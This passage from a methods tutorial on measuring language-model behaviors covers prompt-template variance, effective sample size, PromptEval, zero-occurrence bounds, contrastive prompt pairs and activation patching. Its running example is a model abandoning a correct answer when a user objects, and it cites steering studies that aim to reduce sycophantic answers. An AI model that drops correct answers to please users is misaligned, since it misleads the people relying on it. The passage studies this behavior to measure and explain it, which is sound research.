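Hua and colleagues also had three students grade the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which the researchers read as evidence of stability. But it changed at least once for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

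A model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when its correctness on individual questions changes. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's accuracy hardly moved between templates, yet the students found that 14% of its sampled questions switched between right and wrong at least once. If a new wording makes the model fail on three questions it used to get right and succeed on three it used to get wrong, the total stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the variance of each question across templates as well as the variance of the template averages. It leaves out questions that the model never gets right, because their lack of variance makes the model look steadier than it is. For interpretability, the individual questions matter more than the average, because each change in correctness is a change in what the model computed.

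The studies that Hua and colleagues criticize have different weaknesses. Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities, which is one of the suspect methods, and found even larger gaps when they matched the text of the reply. Both methods score strictly, so their 76-point gap may include a large scoring error. Cao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so strict scoring can't explain the large gap they found between the best and worst wordings. But they picked the best and worst separately for each request, which turns any noise in the judging into a larger gap. Their requests were also open-ended, and the quality of an essay can vary more than the correctness of a multiple-choice answer.

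Judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent instructions to the judge led to different majority preferences in 5 of 20 cases. Hua and colleagues probably had less trouble with this, because checking a reply against a known answer is easier than choosing the better of two replies. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can also give different verdicts on the identical prompt, so a test of rewording has to measure this variation separately.

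For objections, the judge has to decide whether the reply still commits to the correct answer. The grader in the study by Aamir and Bin Adil made this kind of mistake when it counted "I have no friends" as giving in. One way to check is to score the same replies with two scorers and have people read the cases where they disagree. If the differences between wordings shrink under the better scorer, they were partly artifacts of the other scorer.

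The dispute also affects the logit difference. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies starts with "I", so the logits of the option letters at the first position poorly predict its answer. Any study that scores a single token needs every template to make the model answer at that token.

### The effective number of prompts

Suppose a researcher has 20 templates and fills the slots of each in 50 ways, which makes 1,000 prompts. The model shows the behavior on 60% of them. If the prompts were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, would be

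$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. But two prompts from the same template share most of their words, so their scores tend to agree. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two fillings of the same template. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between templates. With $m$ fillings per template, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than under independence by a factor called the design effect:

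$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$$

for $\rho = 0.3$. The 1,000 prompts carry as much information as $1000/15.7 \approx 64$ independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 15.7, to about 6.1 points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 48% to 72%, where the naive calculation gives 57% to 63%.

We can see where the error comes from by splitting the variance. The total variance of a score is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Of this, 30% lies between templates (0.072) and the rest within them (0.168). With $k$ templates, the squared standard error is

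$$\frac{0.072}{k} + \frac{0.168}{km}$$

More fillings reduce only the second term, whereas more templates reduce both.

| Templates | Fillings of each | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts from the same twenty templates lowers the error from 7.3 to 6.0 points, while spreading 1,000 prompts over 200 templates lowers it to 2.3.

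Real benchmarks show effects of this size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors that allow for correlation within groups of related questions. This raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on a set of math problems translated into several languages. On another reading test, it hardly changed the error. Miller's formula needs no assumed value of $\rho$, because it multiplies the deviations of each pair of scores in a group and adds up the products. When all templates have the same number of fillings, a simple shortcut is to compute the rate for each template and treat the twenty rates as the data. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for this kind of calculation.

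### Adding templates or fillings

Enevoldsen and colleagues measured both terms on their benchmark, which has 100 math problem templates with 20 fillings each. One model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points with all 100 templates and 7.26 points with ten. Going from 10 to 20 fillings reduced the error by only 3%. Differences between templates accounted for 93% of the remaining variance, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.4. They would need about 400 templates to halve the error. Ten templates were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.96.

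Their templates are different math problems, so the 93% includes differences in difficulty and doesn't measure the effect of wording. That figure also depends on how much the fillings change. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that their fillings vary names, numbers and surface details, and that additional fillings would help more if they also changed a problem's structure.

In the running example, the wording of the objection is the template and the trivia question is the filling. If every wording is combined with the same questions, prompts that share a question form a group too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* splits the variance in such designs into parts for the items, the prompt variants, repeated runs and their interactions. Each part shrinks only when its own count grows. In the data of Islam and colleagues, the variance on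 the log-odds scale divided by the count is 0.22 for questions (23 in total) and 0.05 for wordings (four for each kind of message), so adding questions would have improved their average more than adding wordings.

Whether to add templates also depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. If the behavior is defined over exactly these twenty templates, the first term disappears because there is no uncertainty about other templates. The standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.168/1000}$, or 1.3 points, and only more fillings can reduce it further. If the twenty templates stand for all the ways people might say the same thing, the error is 6.1 points and the researcher needs more templates. Many reports compute the smaller error but describe the result as if it covered all phrasings.

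Templates usually cost more than fillings, because somebody has to check their meaning. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of fillings per template is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_F} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

where $c_T$ is the cost of a new template and $c_F$ the cost of running one filling. If a template costs as much as 100 fillings and $\rho$ is 0.3, this gives about 15. With a $\rho$ of 0.01, it gives about 100. A small pilot study with a few fillings of many templates is enough for a rough estimate of $\rho$.

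Researchers can also sample more replies to each prompt, but this reduces only the part of the estimate's variance that comes from randomness within prompts. In an example by Miller, the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two replies per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of replies cuts it by more than two thirds. Reading the probability directly from the logits achieves the full reduction without extra replies, provided the answer is a single token. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce the variance. In the same example with true-or-false answers, doing so rounds every probability to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

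Running two models on the same prompts also makes comparisons more precise, because prompts that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the two sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, and there is no sampling noise, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference compared with independently chosen prompts.

Conclusions about individual questions need more wordings than conclusions about an average. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran 2,365 science questions under 32 prompt configurations to measure how reliably one configuration identifies the questions that are hard for a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single configuration was at most 0.65 for every model. The reliability of the mean over all 32 was at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. A researcher who uses one wording to find the questions on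 which a model gives in will therefore include some on which it gives in only because of that wording.

### Estimating a hundred templates from a few runs

Testing every question under 100 templates takes a hundred times as many model responses as an ordinary evaluation using one template. PromptEval, which Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the full results from a small part of the question-template pairs.

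With a budget of two ordinary evaluations, each template is tested on only one question in fifty. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, that is about five questions per template in an average subject. The simplest estimate of a template's accuracy is its average over those five, but this has a standard error of about 22 points when the accuracy is 60%. Some templates would look excellent and others terrible by luck, and the estimated spread between templates would be far too wide.

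PromptEval corrects for this with a model from educational testing. It gives each template $i$ a value $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. It picks combinations of template and question so that all templates get about equally many runs, and so do all questions.
2. It fits the values of $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$ to the observed answers, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
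3. It predicts the probability of a correct answer for every combination that nobody ran.
4. For each template, it averages the observed answers together with the predictions, and it reads the quantiles from the resulting 100 accuracies.

The results for one template thus help to interpret the results for another. If a template did well on five questions and other templates did too, the fitted model attributes the success to easy questions. PromptEval can also use features of the templates themselves, such as line breaks or a numerical summary of the text, so that the estimate for one template draws on the results for similar ones. This improved the estimates in most of the tests.

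Polo and colleagues had run 15 open models on the full grid for MMLU, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. They report accurate estimates of the quantiles across the 100 templates using only as many runs as two single-prompt evaluations. Estimating the median took the fewest runs, and estimating extremes such as the 5th and 95th percentiles took more. In the full data, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points within a subject for most models, and much smaller when averaged over all subjects.

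The method assumes that a template's advantage, measured on the log-odds scale, is the same for every question. A wording that helps with history and hurts with arithmetic breaks this assumption, and the guarantee that the estimates converge depends on it. For objections, we can replace "correct" with "gives in" and estimate how often the model gives in under each of 100 wordings. This would work well if some wordings were more forceful than others across all questions, but less well if an appeal to experts moved the model only on medical questions. Predicted outcomes can't replace real ones in a study of activations, because the researcher has to run each prompt anyway to record them. Polo and colleagues also leave open how to choose the 100 templates.

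### When the behavior never occurs

Suppose that a model never gives in on $n$ independent prompts. The estimated rate is 0, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. Instead, we can ask how high the true rate could be without making this result implausible. If the rate is $r$, the probability of no occurrence is $(1-r)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

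$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives this "rule of three" from the approximations $\log(1-r) \approx -r$ and $\log(0.05) \approx -3$. If the behavior never occurs in 1,000 independent prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.3%. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a collection match a description, uses the 90% confidence version, about $2.3/n$.

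The result does not show that the behavior is impossible. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 discussion of medical risks. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 cases in a million conversations, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent prompts. The result also does not show that the behavior ever happens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero when the sample contains no harmful output.

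Independence matters even more here than it does for an average. A thousand replies to one prompt limit $p(x)$ for that prompt only. With 20 templates and 50 fillings each, the limit depends on $\rho$, which we can't estimate from these data because all the scores are the same. If we assume $\rho = 0.3$ as before, the effective number of prompts is 64 and the limit is about 4.7%. In the worst case, every template either always produces the behavior or never does, so the researcher has only 20 independent observations, and up to 14% of wordings could still make the model give in every time.

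## What does a contrasting prompt add to the definition?

A behavior rate shows how often a model drops a correct answer after an objection, but a researcher needs a second prompt for comparison to find out whether the objection is the reason. Suppose the rate is 30%. If the model also drops 28% of its correct answers after a neutral remark, the objection itself explains very little of that rate.

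A contrastive pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature meant to cause the behavior. The clean prompt calls for the behavior and the corrupted prompt does not. The terms "clean" and "corrupted" come from activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other. Despite its name, the corrupted prompt is usually an ordinary sentence.

### From a score to a difference

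Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the behavior itself as a difference. For a clean prompt $x_1$ and a corrupted prompt $x_0$, it is

$$Q(x_1, x_0) = M(x_1) - M(x_0)$$

where $M$ is a score such as the logit difference. The candidate tokens in $M$ stay the same for both prompts, so only the prompt changes.

One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement. "The book on the table" takes a singular verb such as "is", and "The books on the table" a plural verb such as "are". Let $M$ be the total probability of the singular verbs minus that of the plural verbs. If a model gives singular verbs 30% and plural verbs 5% after the clean prompt, $M$ is 0.25. If it gives singular verbs 4% and plural verbs 24% after the corrupted prompt, $M$ is −0.20, so $Q$ is 0.45.

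The subtraction removes any preference that doesn't depend on the subject. Suppose the score is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". It equals $b+g$ on the clean prompt and $b-g$ on the corrupted one, where $b$ is the model's general preference for "is" and $g$ is its response to the number of the subject, so $Q = 2g$. A model with $b=3$ and $g=0$ and a model with $b=1$ and $g=2$ both score 3 on "The book on the table", but $Q$ is 0 for the first, which always prefers "is", and 4 for the second.

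The noun "table" is also singular in both prompts, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would have a $Q$ of 0. If the corrupted prompt were "The books on the tables", such a model could have as large a $Q$ as one that matches the verb to the subject.

For the running example, the clean prompt could end with "I think that answer is wrong" and the corrupted prompt with "I think that answer is short". Both conversations contain the same question, the same correct first answer and the same closing request to give the final answer as a single letter. The score is the logit of a wrong option minus the logit of the right one. Here are invented values for two questions:

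| | Score after "wrong" | Score after "short" | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.5 | −4.0 | 4.5 |
| Second question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the other options have negligible probability, the model gives in to the objection 62% of the time on both questions. After the neutral remark, it would almost never have changed its answer on the first question. On the second, it would have done so 57% of the time, so the objection has little effect to explain. Values of $Q$ this close to 0 also distort any measure that divides by them.

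$M$ can also be a rate. Huang and Zhang measured increases in changed verdicts, which are differences in such a rate between conversations with and without the user's confident opinion. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of any extra message. Using a neutral message of equal length in place of the opinion can separate them, and it also keeps the two conversations aligned token by token, which makes their activations easier to compare.

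### What the contrast holds constant

A prompt gives a model many pieces of information, and the contrasting prompt determines which of them a study is about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian version locates where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact to recall.

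A contrast between two prompts can't reveal components that do the same thing on both, even if they are essential to the answer. In another of their examples, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that recognizes political leaders or one that makes the answer a country.

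Indirect object identification allows many contrasting prompts. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The table, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, lists only the names in each corrupted version.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What stays constant | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | The two names and their order | Which name repeats, and so both the answer and its position |
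| John, Mary … Mary | The position of the repeated name | Which person has which role |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | The pattern of repetition | The names themselves |
| Mary, John … Alice | The two names at the start | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | The sentence around the names | All the names, and whether any repeats |

The first version swaps the giver, so the sentence still has a right answer, but it is now "John". The last version removes everything the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues used unrelated names like these as a reference in their original study.

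The choice of contrasting prompt affects which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2 small, four S-Inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), most of their signal encodes position, specifically whether to ignore the first name or the second. This signal reverses between the two prompts in the first row of the table. In the second row, the repeated name is in second position in both prompts, so the signal hardly changes and the comparison would largely miss these heads.

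In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of contrasting prompt affected which heads they detected. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the first row, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three main heads that copy the answer into the output. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence to random ones, nearly every variant of their method found all three copying heads. A researcher who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that two of the copying heads were unimportant.

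The size of $Q$ also depends on the contrast. On the sentences used by Wang and colleagues, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 3.56. If the names and their order are balanced, swapping the giver reverses this to −3.56 on average, so $Q$ is about 7.1. If the corrupted sentence instead uses three unrelated names, neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in it, and the average difference between their logits is about 0, so $Q$ is about 3.6. The model and its performance on the clean sentences are the same in both cases.

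Some scores work badly with some contrasting prompts. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda found that when the contrasting prompt used three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Restoring one of these heads could lower that probability by at most 0.0005, so they could not detect the heads using probability. They could still detect them using the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

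### Narrow and wide contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming an explanation. Their toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, the experiment shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary, but not which word each depends on. Replacing only "Peace" affects only the neuron, while replacing only "Nobel" affects both the head and the neuron.

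To confirm the whole explanation, a researcher needs prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. If some necessary information is the same in both prompts, a component outside the circuit could supply it without anyone noticing.

The objection example needs more than one narrow contrast. "Wrong" differs from "short" in meaning but is also more negative, so a component that reacts to negative words would affect $Q$. A second contrast could compare "I think that answer is wrong" with "I think that spelling is wrong", which keeps the negative word but changes the target of the objection. Components that matter in both contrasts are better candidates for handling objections to the answer.

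Results that differ between contrasts are hard to interpret without this kind of control. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the names in indirect object identification and altering the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary. We can't tell from the model's outputs alone whether the mechanism differs or whether each contrasting prompt leaves different information unchanged.

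### Edited prompts, averages and noise

Besides using a second prompt as the reference, researchers can replace an activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value after they add random noise to the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that there is little agreement on which is best.

Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison of edited prompts and noise. To edit a prompt, they replaced its key words with similar ones of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". To add noise, they added random numbers to the embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

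On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda measured how much each group of neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL contributed to recalling the fact. With noise, the contribution peaked clearly around layer 16. With edited prompts, the peak was much less noticeable. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with edited prompts. An influential earlier claim that models recall facts in these layers relied on noise. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, the edited prompts gave the sharper peak.

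Zhang and Nanda found more direct evidence of a problem with noise in indirect object identification. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When the corrupted prompt was another valid sentence, they did the same for that sentence's right name. When it was a noisy version of the original, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the corrupted prompt was a valid sentence. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, although Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

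Noise also doesn't provide a natural rival answer. The answer to "The Colosseum is in" is "Rome", but a noisy version of "The Eiffel Tower is in" has no particular city as its answer. Zhang and Nanda therefore had to take the rival answer from the edited prompt to compute a logit difference. They recommend edited prompts, with noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. Some later studies still use noise, including *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), which adopted the same threefold standard deviation.

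Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer replacing activations with those from an edited prompt to replacing them with zeros or averages. Zero has no special meaning as an activation and may never occur in practice. An average is somewhat easier to justify, but it depends on the dataset. An average over sentences about giving retains the information that somebody is giving something, whereas an average over general web text does not.

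Switching from edited prompts to averages can change the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried both in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with everything else fixed. On a task that requires completing a date range with a later year, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.57, meaning that 57% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. The circuits failed to reproduce the model's answers on 19% and 20% of the prompts, so this measure gives little reason to prefer either.

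Two methods can agree closely on a circuit that doesn't explain the behavior. On subject-verb agreement, the index was 0.96, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

### Unrelated text as the contrast

Unrelated text is the easiest reference to collect because it requires no careful editing. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested using it in place of a more closely matched contrast. The method finds a circuit and uses it to steer the model, adding vectors to the model's activations to make a behavior less likely.

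The method starts with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. It draws an edge between features in two successive layers of its analysis if both are active on the same prompt and they point in similar directions. Each edge then gets the score

$$S = P(\text{edge} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{edge} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

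where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the edge appears. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges and averages the directions of their features to make the steering vectors. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that such edges only suggest a causal connection. The score has the same form as $Q$, but it compares two sets of prompts instead of matched pairs.

In the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the target prompts stayed fixed and only the contrast prompts changed. The edge overlap in the table is the Jaccard index with the original circuit. The effect is the reduction in the average probability of toxic text or of a sycophantic answer.

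| Contrast prompts | Toxic text: edge overlap | Toxic text: effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same source | 0.818 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.364 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

For toxic text, using OpenWebText changed nearly all the edges, but steering still worked. The new steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. Averaging over many features apparently preserved much of the direction even though the features had different connections. This is enough for someone who only wants less toxic text, but successful steering is weak evidence for a particular circuit, because it worked with two circuits that had only 7% of their edges in common.

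Using unrelated texts as contrast prompts made discovery fail completely for sycophancy. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions in which a user introduces themselves and states an opinion. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the score cannot isolate sycophancy unless the contrast prompts share the multiple-choice format.

Suppose that one edge responds to the multiple-choice format and appears on 95% of the target prompts, while an edge related to sycophancy appears on 60%. If the contrast prompts are Wikipedia articles, where neither edge appears, the edges score 0.95 and 0.60. Enough format edges like this one would fill all 30 places. If the contrast prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the format edge appears on 95% of them too, and its score falls to 0. The sycophancy edge might appear on 20% of them, which would leave it with a score of 0.40.

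This explanation is convincing for the Wikipedia and web texts, but it doesn't explain the second row of the table. A new draw from the same source should have had the right format, yet the effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as noise elsewhere. When they randomly redrew both the target and the contrast prompts, the edge overlap was similarly low, at 0.22, but the effect was 0.073. So the right format isn't always enough, and the particular contrast prompts may also matter. These results come from one small model and a few draws.

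### How much noise?

A researcher who uses noise as the reference still has to decide how much to add. Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5, in GPT-2 small. At each amplitude, they generated corrupted inputs with different random noise, searched for circuits and measured how much the circuits overlapped.

The circuits changed with the noise amplitude and were least stable near 0.2, where the Jaccard index varied most relative to its mean. Méloux and colleagues interpret the change in circuits as a change in the question. As the noise gets stronger, the experiment tests which components carry the effect of a large disturbance rather than a small one.

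They don't establish why the instability peaks where it does. One plausible reason is that weak noise leaves the words recognizable and strong noise always destroys them, while intermediate noise destroys them on some draws but not others. This would fit an observation Heimersheim and Nanda take from the earlier comparison of methods, that a model can still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than usual. The value of 0.2 probably doesn't carry over to other models, because their embeddings can have a different scale.

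Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of amplitudes. A component that appears at every amplitude tested is a stronger finding than one that appears only near 0.2. The same advice applies to edited prompts, where the researcher can vary the kind of edit instead of its strength.

### Specifying a distribution of pairs

Once the behavior is a difference, a list of clean prompts no longer defines it. The prompt distribution has to assign a weight to each pair, and the average behavior is

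$$\bar{Q} = \sum_{(x_1,x_0)} w(x_1,x_0)\,Q(x_1,x_0)$$

Méloux and colleagues define a component's importance as an average over the joint distribution of clean and corrupted inputs. Two researchers who use the same thousand clean sentences but corrupt them differently are therefore estimating different quantities, and collecting more sentences won't make their results agree.

With equal weights, the average $\bar{Q}$ is the mean score of the clean prompts minus the mean score of the corrupted ones, so it doesn't depend on how the prompts are paired. But changing the pairs changes the individual values of $Q$. If "The book on the table" is paired with "The keys near the door", the difference in their scores and activations reflects the change of nouns and preposition as well as the change in number. A study of model internals compares activations within pairs, so it depends on close matching.

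Pairs that share a clean prompt, like prompts made from one template, are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. The direction of the contrast also needs balancing. If every clean prompt has a singular subject, a component that only promotes singular verbs will seem to handle agreement in general. Using the plural sentence as the clean prompt in half of the pairs helps distinguish such a component from one that handles both singular and plural agreement.

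Within each pair, a researcher should match the following:

- The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with the changed words in the same positions. This depends on the model's tokenizer, so counting words is not enough.
- The rest of the text should be identical, including the question, the model's first answer, any instructions and the answer format.
- The score should use the same candidate tokens at the same position in both prompts, and the model should be about to answer at that position.
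- The changed words should be similar in tone, frequency and grammatical role. Where this is impossible, as with "wrong" and "short", a second contrast with a different flaw can help.
- Both prompts should be equally natural inputs for the model. Zhang and Nanda met this condition by making each corrupted prompt one that could equally have served as a clean prompt.

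## Which prompts should activation patching be run on?

Activation patching tests whether one part of a model carries the difference between the two prompts of a contrastive pair. The result holds only for that pair, so a researcher has to repeat the test on many pairs to draw a conclusion about a behavior. That conclusion then depends on which pairs the researcher uses.

### Patching one pair

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes a patching experiment as two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a text. For indirect object identification, with invented numbers, the steps are:

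1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and save its activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the apple, and save those activations too. The logit difference is now −3.5.
3. Run it on one of the prompts again, but replace a single activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with the value saved from the other prompt. The model computes everything downstream from the replaced value, and the researcher records the new logit difference.

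The third run can go in either direction. Inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run might lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 2, an effect of 1.5. Restoring the clean activation in the corrupted run might raise it from −3.5 to −1, an effect of 2.5.

The two directions can give results that differ much more than this. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" into the output and either is enough. Inserting a corrupted activation into one head changes little, while restoring one head brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring one does nothing. GPT-2 small has some redundancy, because backup heads copy the name when researchers disable the main copying heads. Inserting corrupted activations can therefore make a main head look less important than it is. Running both directions guards against this. A patch that changes nothing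 doesn't prove that the information is elsewhere.

Méloux and colleagues define the effect of a component or edge $e$ in the inserting direction. Let $a_e(x)$ be its activation on prompt $x$, and let $Y(x, a)$ be the score when the model reads $x$ while $e$ has the activation $a$. Then

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, a_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, a_e(x))$$

This is −1.5 in the example, so a component that supports the behavior has a negative effect. Swapping the prompts gives the restoring effect $S(e, x_{\text{corr}}, x)$, which is 2.5. Several popular methods for finding circuits use the restoring direction, so a report has to state which direction it uses.

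### How much the effect varies between pairs

The average effect over the distribution of pairs is

$$\mu_e = \sum_{(x,\,x_{\text{corr}})} w(x, x_{\text{corr}})\,S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})$$

Computing edge effects exactly takes separate runs for every edge and every pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so most studies estimate the effects from gradients instead. Méloux and colleagues did the exact computation in this one model. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. Since these values are exact, the variation can't come from approximation error.

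It isn't entirely clear which task this figure describes. According to the text, the experiment used indirect object identification, but the main figure's caption names Greater-Than, which involves completing a date range with a later year. An appendix shows the same analysis for indirect object identification, and the list of limitations mentions both tasks, so the experiment probably covered both and one description names the wrong task.

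Effects with a standard deviation of half their mean can be distributed in very different ways. Suppose an edge's effects have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They could form a bell curve, with about two thirds of pairs between 0.5 and 1.5. They could also be 1.25 on 80% of pairs and 0 on the other 20%, or 0.5 on half of the pairs and 1.5 on the other half. Only in the second case is the edge irrelevant to a fifth of the prompts.

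More data alone wouldn't show which of these edges the model has, even though 100 independent pairs would reduce the standard error of the mean to only 5% of the mean. To find out, the researcher has to plot the individual effects or sort them into groups.

### Keeping only the prompts that show the behavior

Many studies discard the prompts on which the model fails. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, wrote 3,000 indirect object identification prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen wordings and two name orders, but traced circuits only for the prompts the model answered correctly. Their tracing method doesn't use patching, but the same selection is common in patching studies. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses a milder filter, testing each model only on tasks where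 its accuracy is reasonable, on the grounds that circuits are meaningful only for behaviors the model shows reliably.

Prompts that show the behavior give activation patching a clearer signal, because patching needs the model's output to differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the model prefers "John" after both, there may be little to restore. Prompts that show the behavior are also the relevant ones for a researcher who wants to know how the model produces a right answer.

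But the filter conditions on the outcome. Suppose a behavior has a rate of 0.6, and that the model always shows it on 60% of the prompts and never on the rest. The average effect over the whole distribution is

$$\mu_e = 0.6\,\mu_{e,\text{shown}} + 0.4\,\mu_{e,\text{absent}}$$

and the filtered study measures only $\mu_{e,\text{shown}}$. Say that restoring a certain head raises the logit difference by 2 on the prompts that show the behavior. If its effect on the others is 0, the head's failure to respond there could be the reason that the behavior is absent. If its effect there is also 2, the head works as usual and something else outweighs it. The filtered data are identical in both cases, so they can't explain the missing 40%.

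Filtering can also create a pattern that the model doesn't have. Suppose two heads are each active on half of the prompts, independently of each other, and the model shows the behavior whenever at least one is active, which is on 75% of the prompts. Among the prompts that pass the filter, the second head is active every time the first is inactive, but only half of the time when the first is active. The second head therefore looks like a backup for the first, even though in the full set it is active on half of the prompts whether or not the first is active.

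If a model shows the behavior with the same probability on every prompt, as Model A does, sorting prompts by one sampled reply separates them only by chance. Prompts should therefore be sorted by the logit difference or by a probability estimated from several replies.

### Two families and three heads

Averaging can mislead even when nobody filters the prompts. Suppose the prompts fall into two equally large prompt families, and the model uses similar circuits on the prompts within each family. The table shows how much each of three heads raises the logit difference.

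| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Head B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

No prompt depends on both A and B, although the averages suggest that A and B produce the behavior together and that C has no role. Disabling A and B together would not expose the mistake. If their effects add up, the logit difference falls by 2 on every prompt, as it could with a real joint mechanism. Disabling A alone exposes the mistake if the researcher looks at the families separately, because the logit difference falls by 2 in one family and not at all in the other.

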